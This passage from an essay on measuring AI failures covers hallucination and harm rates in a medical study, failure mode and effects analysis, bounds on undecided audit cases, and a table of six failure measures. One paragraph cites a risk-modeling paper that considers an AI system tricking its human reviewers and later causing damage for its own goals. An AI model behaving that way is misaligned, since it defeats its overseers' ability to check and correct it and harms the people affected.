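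Neither rate describes ordinary use, because 45 of the questions mentioned something that doesn't exist, such as an invented treatment protocol. On the other 55 questions, only 5 of 275 answers (1.8%) were potentially harmful. Allaf and Ozcan also chose the severity categories themselves, and no patient received any of the advice. The overall hallucination rate was 2.1 to 7.9 times the rate of potentially harmful answers, depending on which of six definitions of "potentially harmful" they used.

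One could reasonably give invented citations more weight than Allaf and Ozcan did. They treated such a citation as an obstacle to checking the AI's answer, but doctors in the CORA study were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have long used *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) to decide which failures to tackle first. A team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail and gives each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10. *Severity* is how bad the consequences could be, *occurrence* is how often the failure happens, and *detection* is how hard it is to notice. Multiplying the scores gives a *risk priority number* of up to 1,000.

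For example, a team might score a chatbot's formatting errors 1 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 1 for detection, for a product of 9. Invented court cases might score 7, 4 and 8, for a product of 224. Ranking failures by this product puts hard-to-notice ones higher than ranking them by complaints would.

The expected harm per output from unnoticed failures is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that go unnoticed and by the average harm those failures cause. Multiplying the three scores does not give this figure, because the scores are only ranks. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), a hospital study, used a scale on which an occurrence score of 5 meant once every six months and 9 meant once every three or four days. A failure scored 9 therefore happens about 50 times as often as one scored 5, though its score is less than twice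 as high.

Very different failures can also get the same number. Shebl and colleagues compare a failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection with another scored 8, 3 and 8. Both products are 192, although the second failure does far more damage when it happens. Adding one point to severity raises the first product by 64 but the second by only 24.

A similar problem affects the overall quality score that Taylor and colleagues used for medical notes. A level 5 error, the most severe kind, lowered a note's score by one point out of four. So did a level 2 error in one category and a level 3 error in another, such as a wrong timeline for a patient's exposure to Covid and a wrongly recorded history of osteoporosis. The median note had a perfect score, which is accurate but gives little information about the 19 notes with serious errors.

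An FMEA can also miss failures that nobody on the team thinks of. Shebl and colleagues compared two hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics with 22 incident reports from the same hospitals. Nine of the incidents were of kinds the teams hadn't listed, and seven of those were omitted doses. The teams also expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may have been too pessimistic, but hospital reports miss too much harm for us to tell from them.

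Measured rates can replace some of the guesses. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* estimates occurrence and detection from a radiotherapy clinic's quality-control data. For an AI system, an audit could be used to estimate occurrence and planted errors to estimate detection, but someone would still have to judge severity.

Some AI failures have no data to measure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies an extension of FMEA to an AI system that learns to trick its human reviewers and later causes damage in pursuit of its own goals. It rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as "low but non-zero", which together give an extreme score. This score is a reason to investigate the risk further, but it can't serve as an estimate of harm, because "low but non-zero" could mean a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

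### Reporting ignorance with bounds

Audits also leave some cases undecided. Suppose experts examine 1,000 randomly chosen answers, settle 900 and find 45 failures among those. The other 100 might depend on facts that only the user knows. If none of those 100 failed, the failure rate in the sample is 45 / 1,000, or 4.5%. If they all failed, it is 145 / 1,000, or 14.5%. Dividing 45 by 900 gives 5%, but this assumes that the undecided answers fail as often as the others. Answers that experts struggle to judge may well fail more often.

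Sampling error widens the range slightly, to roughly 3% to 17% for all the system's answers. A larger sample would reduce that error, but if a tenth of the answers always stay undecided, the ten-point gap will remain. With a sample this large, the company would do better to investigate the 100 undecided answers than to draw another 1,000. Resolving 60 of them would cut the gap to four points.

In the orthodontics study, Allaf and Ozcan checked citations automatically, but some requests to the two databases failed. In 78 answers, the only possible hallucination was a citation they couldn't check because a request had failed. Counting those answers as sound gives a hallucination rate of 74.2%, and counting them as hallucinations gives 89.8%. Even the lower figure could be slightly too high, because a real article that neither database lists would count as a hallucination.

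The same approach works for harm. If a company is confident only that an unnoticed failure does between one and three times as much harm as a noticed one, B could do between 10,000 units less harm than A and 14,000 units more. The company should then report that it doesn't know which system is safer. Assuming that unnoticed failures do twice as much harm, because two is the middle of the range, would make B look slightly worse, but the company would have no evidence for that assumption.

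### Six measures compared

The table lists the main measures of AI failure. The undetected failure rate is the share of outputs that an audit finds to be failures after the user and all routine checks missed them.

| Measure | What it needs | What it misses | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate | Counts of complaints and outputs | Failures that users don't notice or don't report | Hide the complaint button, or make wrong answers more convincing |
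| Override rate | Drafts and the versions that reviewers approved | Errors that reviewers approve | Rush reviewers to lower it, or reward needless edits to make review look careful |
| Overreliance rate | Outputs known to be wrong, and whether users accepted them | How often the system fails, and how often users reject sound answers | Test users on obvious errors |
| Audited failure rate | A random sample and independent experts | Failures that experts don't recognise, and conversations they can't see | Define failure narrowly, or drop undecided cases |
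| Undetected failure rate | An audit, plus a record of what users and checks had recognised | Failures that the audit also misses | Add a check that flags almost everything, and ignore its warnings |
| Expected harm | Numbers of noticed and unnoticed failures, and the average cost of each | Losses that nobody traces, especially rare and severe ones | Choose the costs after seeing which system they favour |

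Incident reports often lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate. Pan and colleagues show why the denominator matters, using data on how often self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during road tests. The companies ranked differently by total events than by events per mile.

Override rates also depend heavily on the reviewer. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across doctors. Of the 960 notes with individual editing data, doctors left 143 unedited.

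The undetected failure rate comes closest to measuring the failures that complaints miss, but it is easy to overstate. Suppose an audit of 1,000 answers finds 50 failures. Users had objected to 12, and an automatic check had flagged another 8. The remaining 30 were not flagged, but some of the users who received them may have noticed the error and said nothing. To find out, the company would have to ask them, and asking could prompt them to recheck the answers. If users had already noticed 10 of the 30, the undetected failure rate is 2% rather than 3%.

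Expected harm is the most useful of these measures for choosing between systems, but it is also the easiest to manipulate. A company can make manipulation harder by deciding how much harm to assign to each kind of failure before it collects the data, and by publishing the numbers of noticed and unnoticed failures separately so that readers can apply their own estimates of harm.

### Whether better measurement is worth its cost

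A basic check can be quick. Doctors in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the assessment form for a note, so 1,000 forms would take about 11 hours. But they were judging notes on their own patients, usually within hours of the visit. An outside expert would need longer, because they would have to listen to the recording first. Most of the doctors also assessed fewer than the 20 notes requested, despite repeated reminders.

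Measuring the harm from rare failures takes much more work. In the example where 1% of unnoticed failures waste twenty hours each, B wastes about 750 more hours of users' time than A per million answers. To find ten of those twenty-hour failures in B, experts would need to review about 31,000 random answers, which would contain around 1,000 unnoticed failures. At 15 minutes per answer, the review would take 7,800 hours, about ten times the extra time B wastes per million answers.

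For a system that gives a billion answers, however, 750,000 hours are at stake, and the same audit is well worth the money. ChatGPT alone was handling 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to figures that Potts and Sudhof cite. A small company could spend its money better by auditing only subjects where a mistake is likely to do serious harm, such as drug doses, and relying on its supplier's figures for the rest.

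The loss of privacy is harder to quantify. Estimating harm requires more personal information than counting failures does, because somebody has to find out what the user did with the answer. Pan and colleagues want AI agents' logs to link each task to the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, any human intervention and the effects. They accept that companies may need to protect sensitive content, provided someone can still reconstruct what happened from the log. Such a detailed log of a conversation about an illness or a divorce would be damaging if it leaked, and users who knew about it might stop asking about these subjects.

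Companies could keep less data by storing only short reports of tags such as "user expresses frustration", like those Potts and Sudhof used, and deleting the text after a few days. But experts could then no longer check whether the tags were right. Keeping the full text of a small random sample, with the users' consent, would allow some checking while exposing far fewer people.

Intrusive measurement is easiest to justify when errors are both harmful and hard to notice. Complaints are probably a good enough measure of bad film recommendations, since viewers notice them and lose an evening at most. But if a company that provides medical advice doesn't follow up with users, it protects their privacy and may also leave some of them taking the wrong dose.
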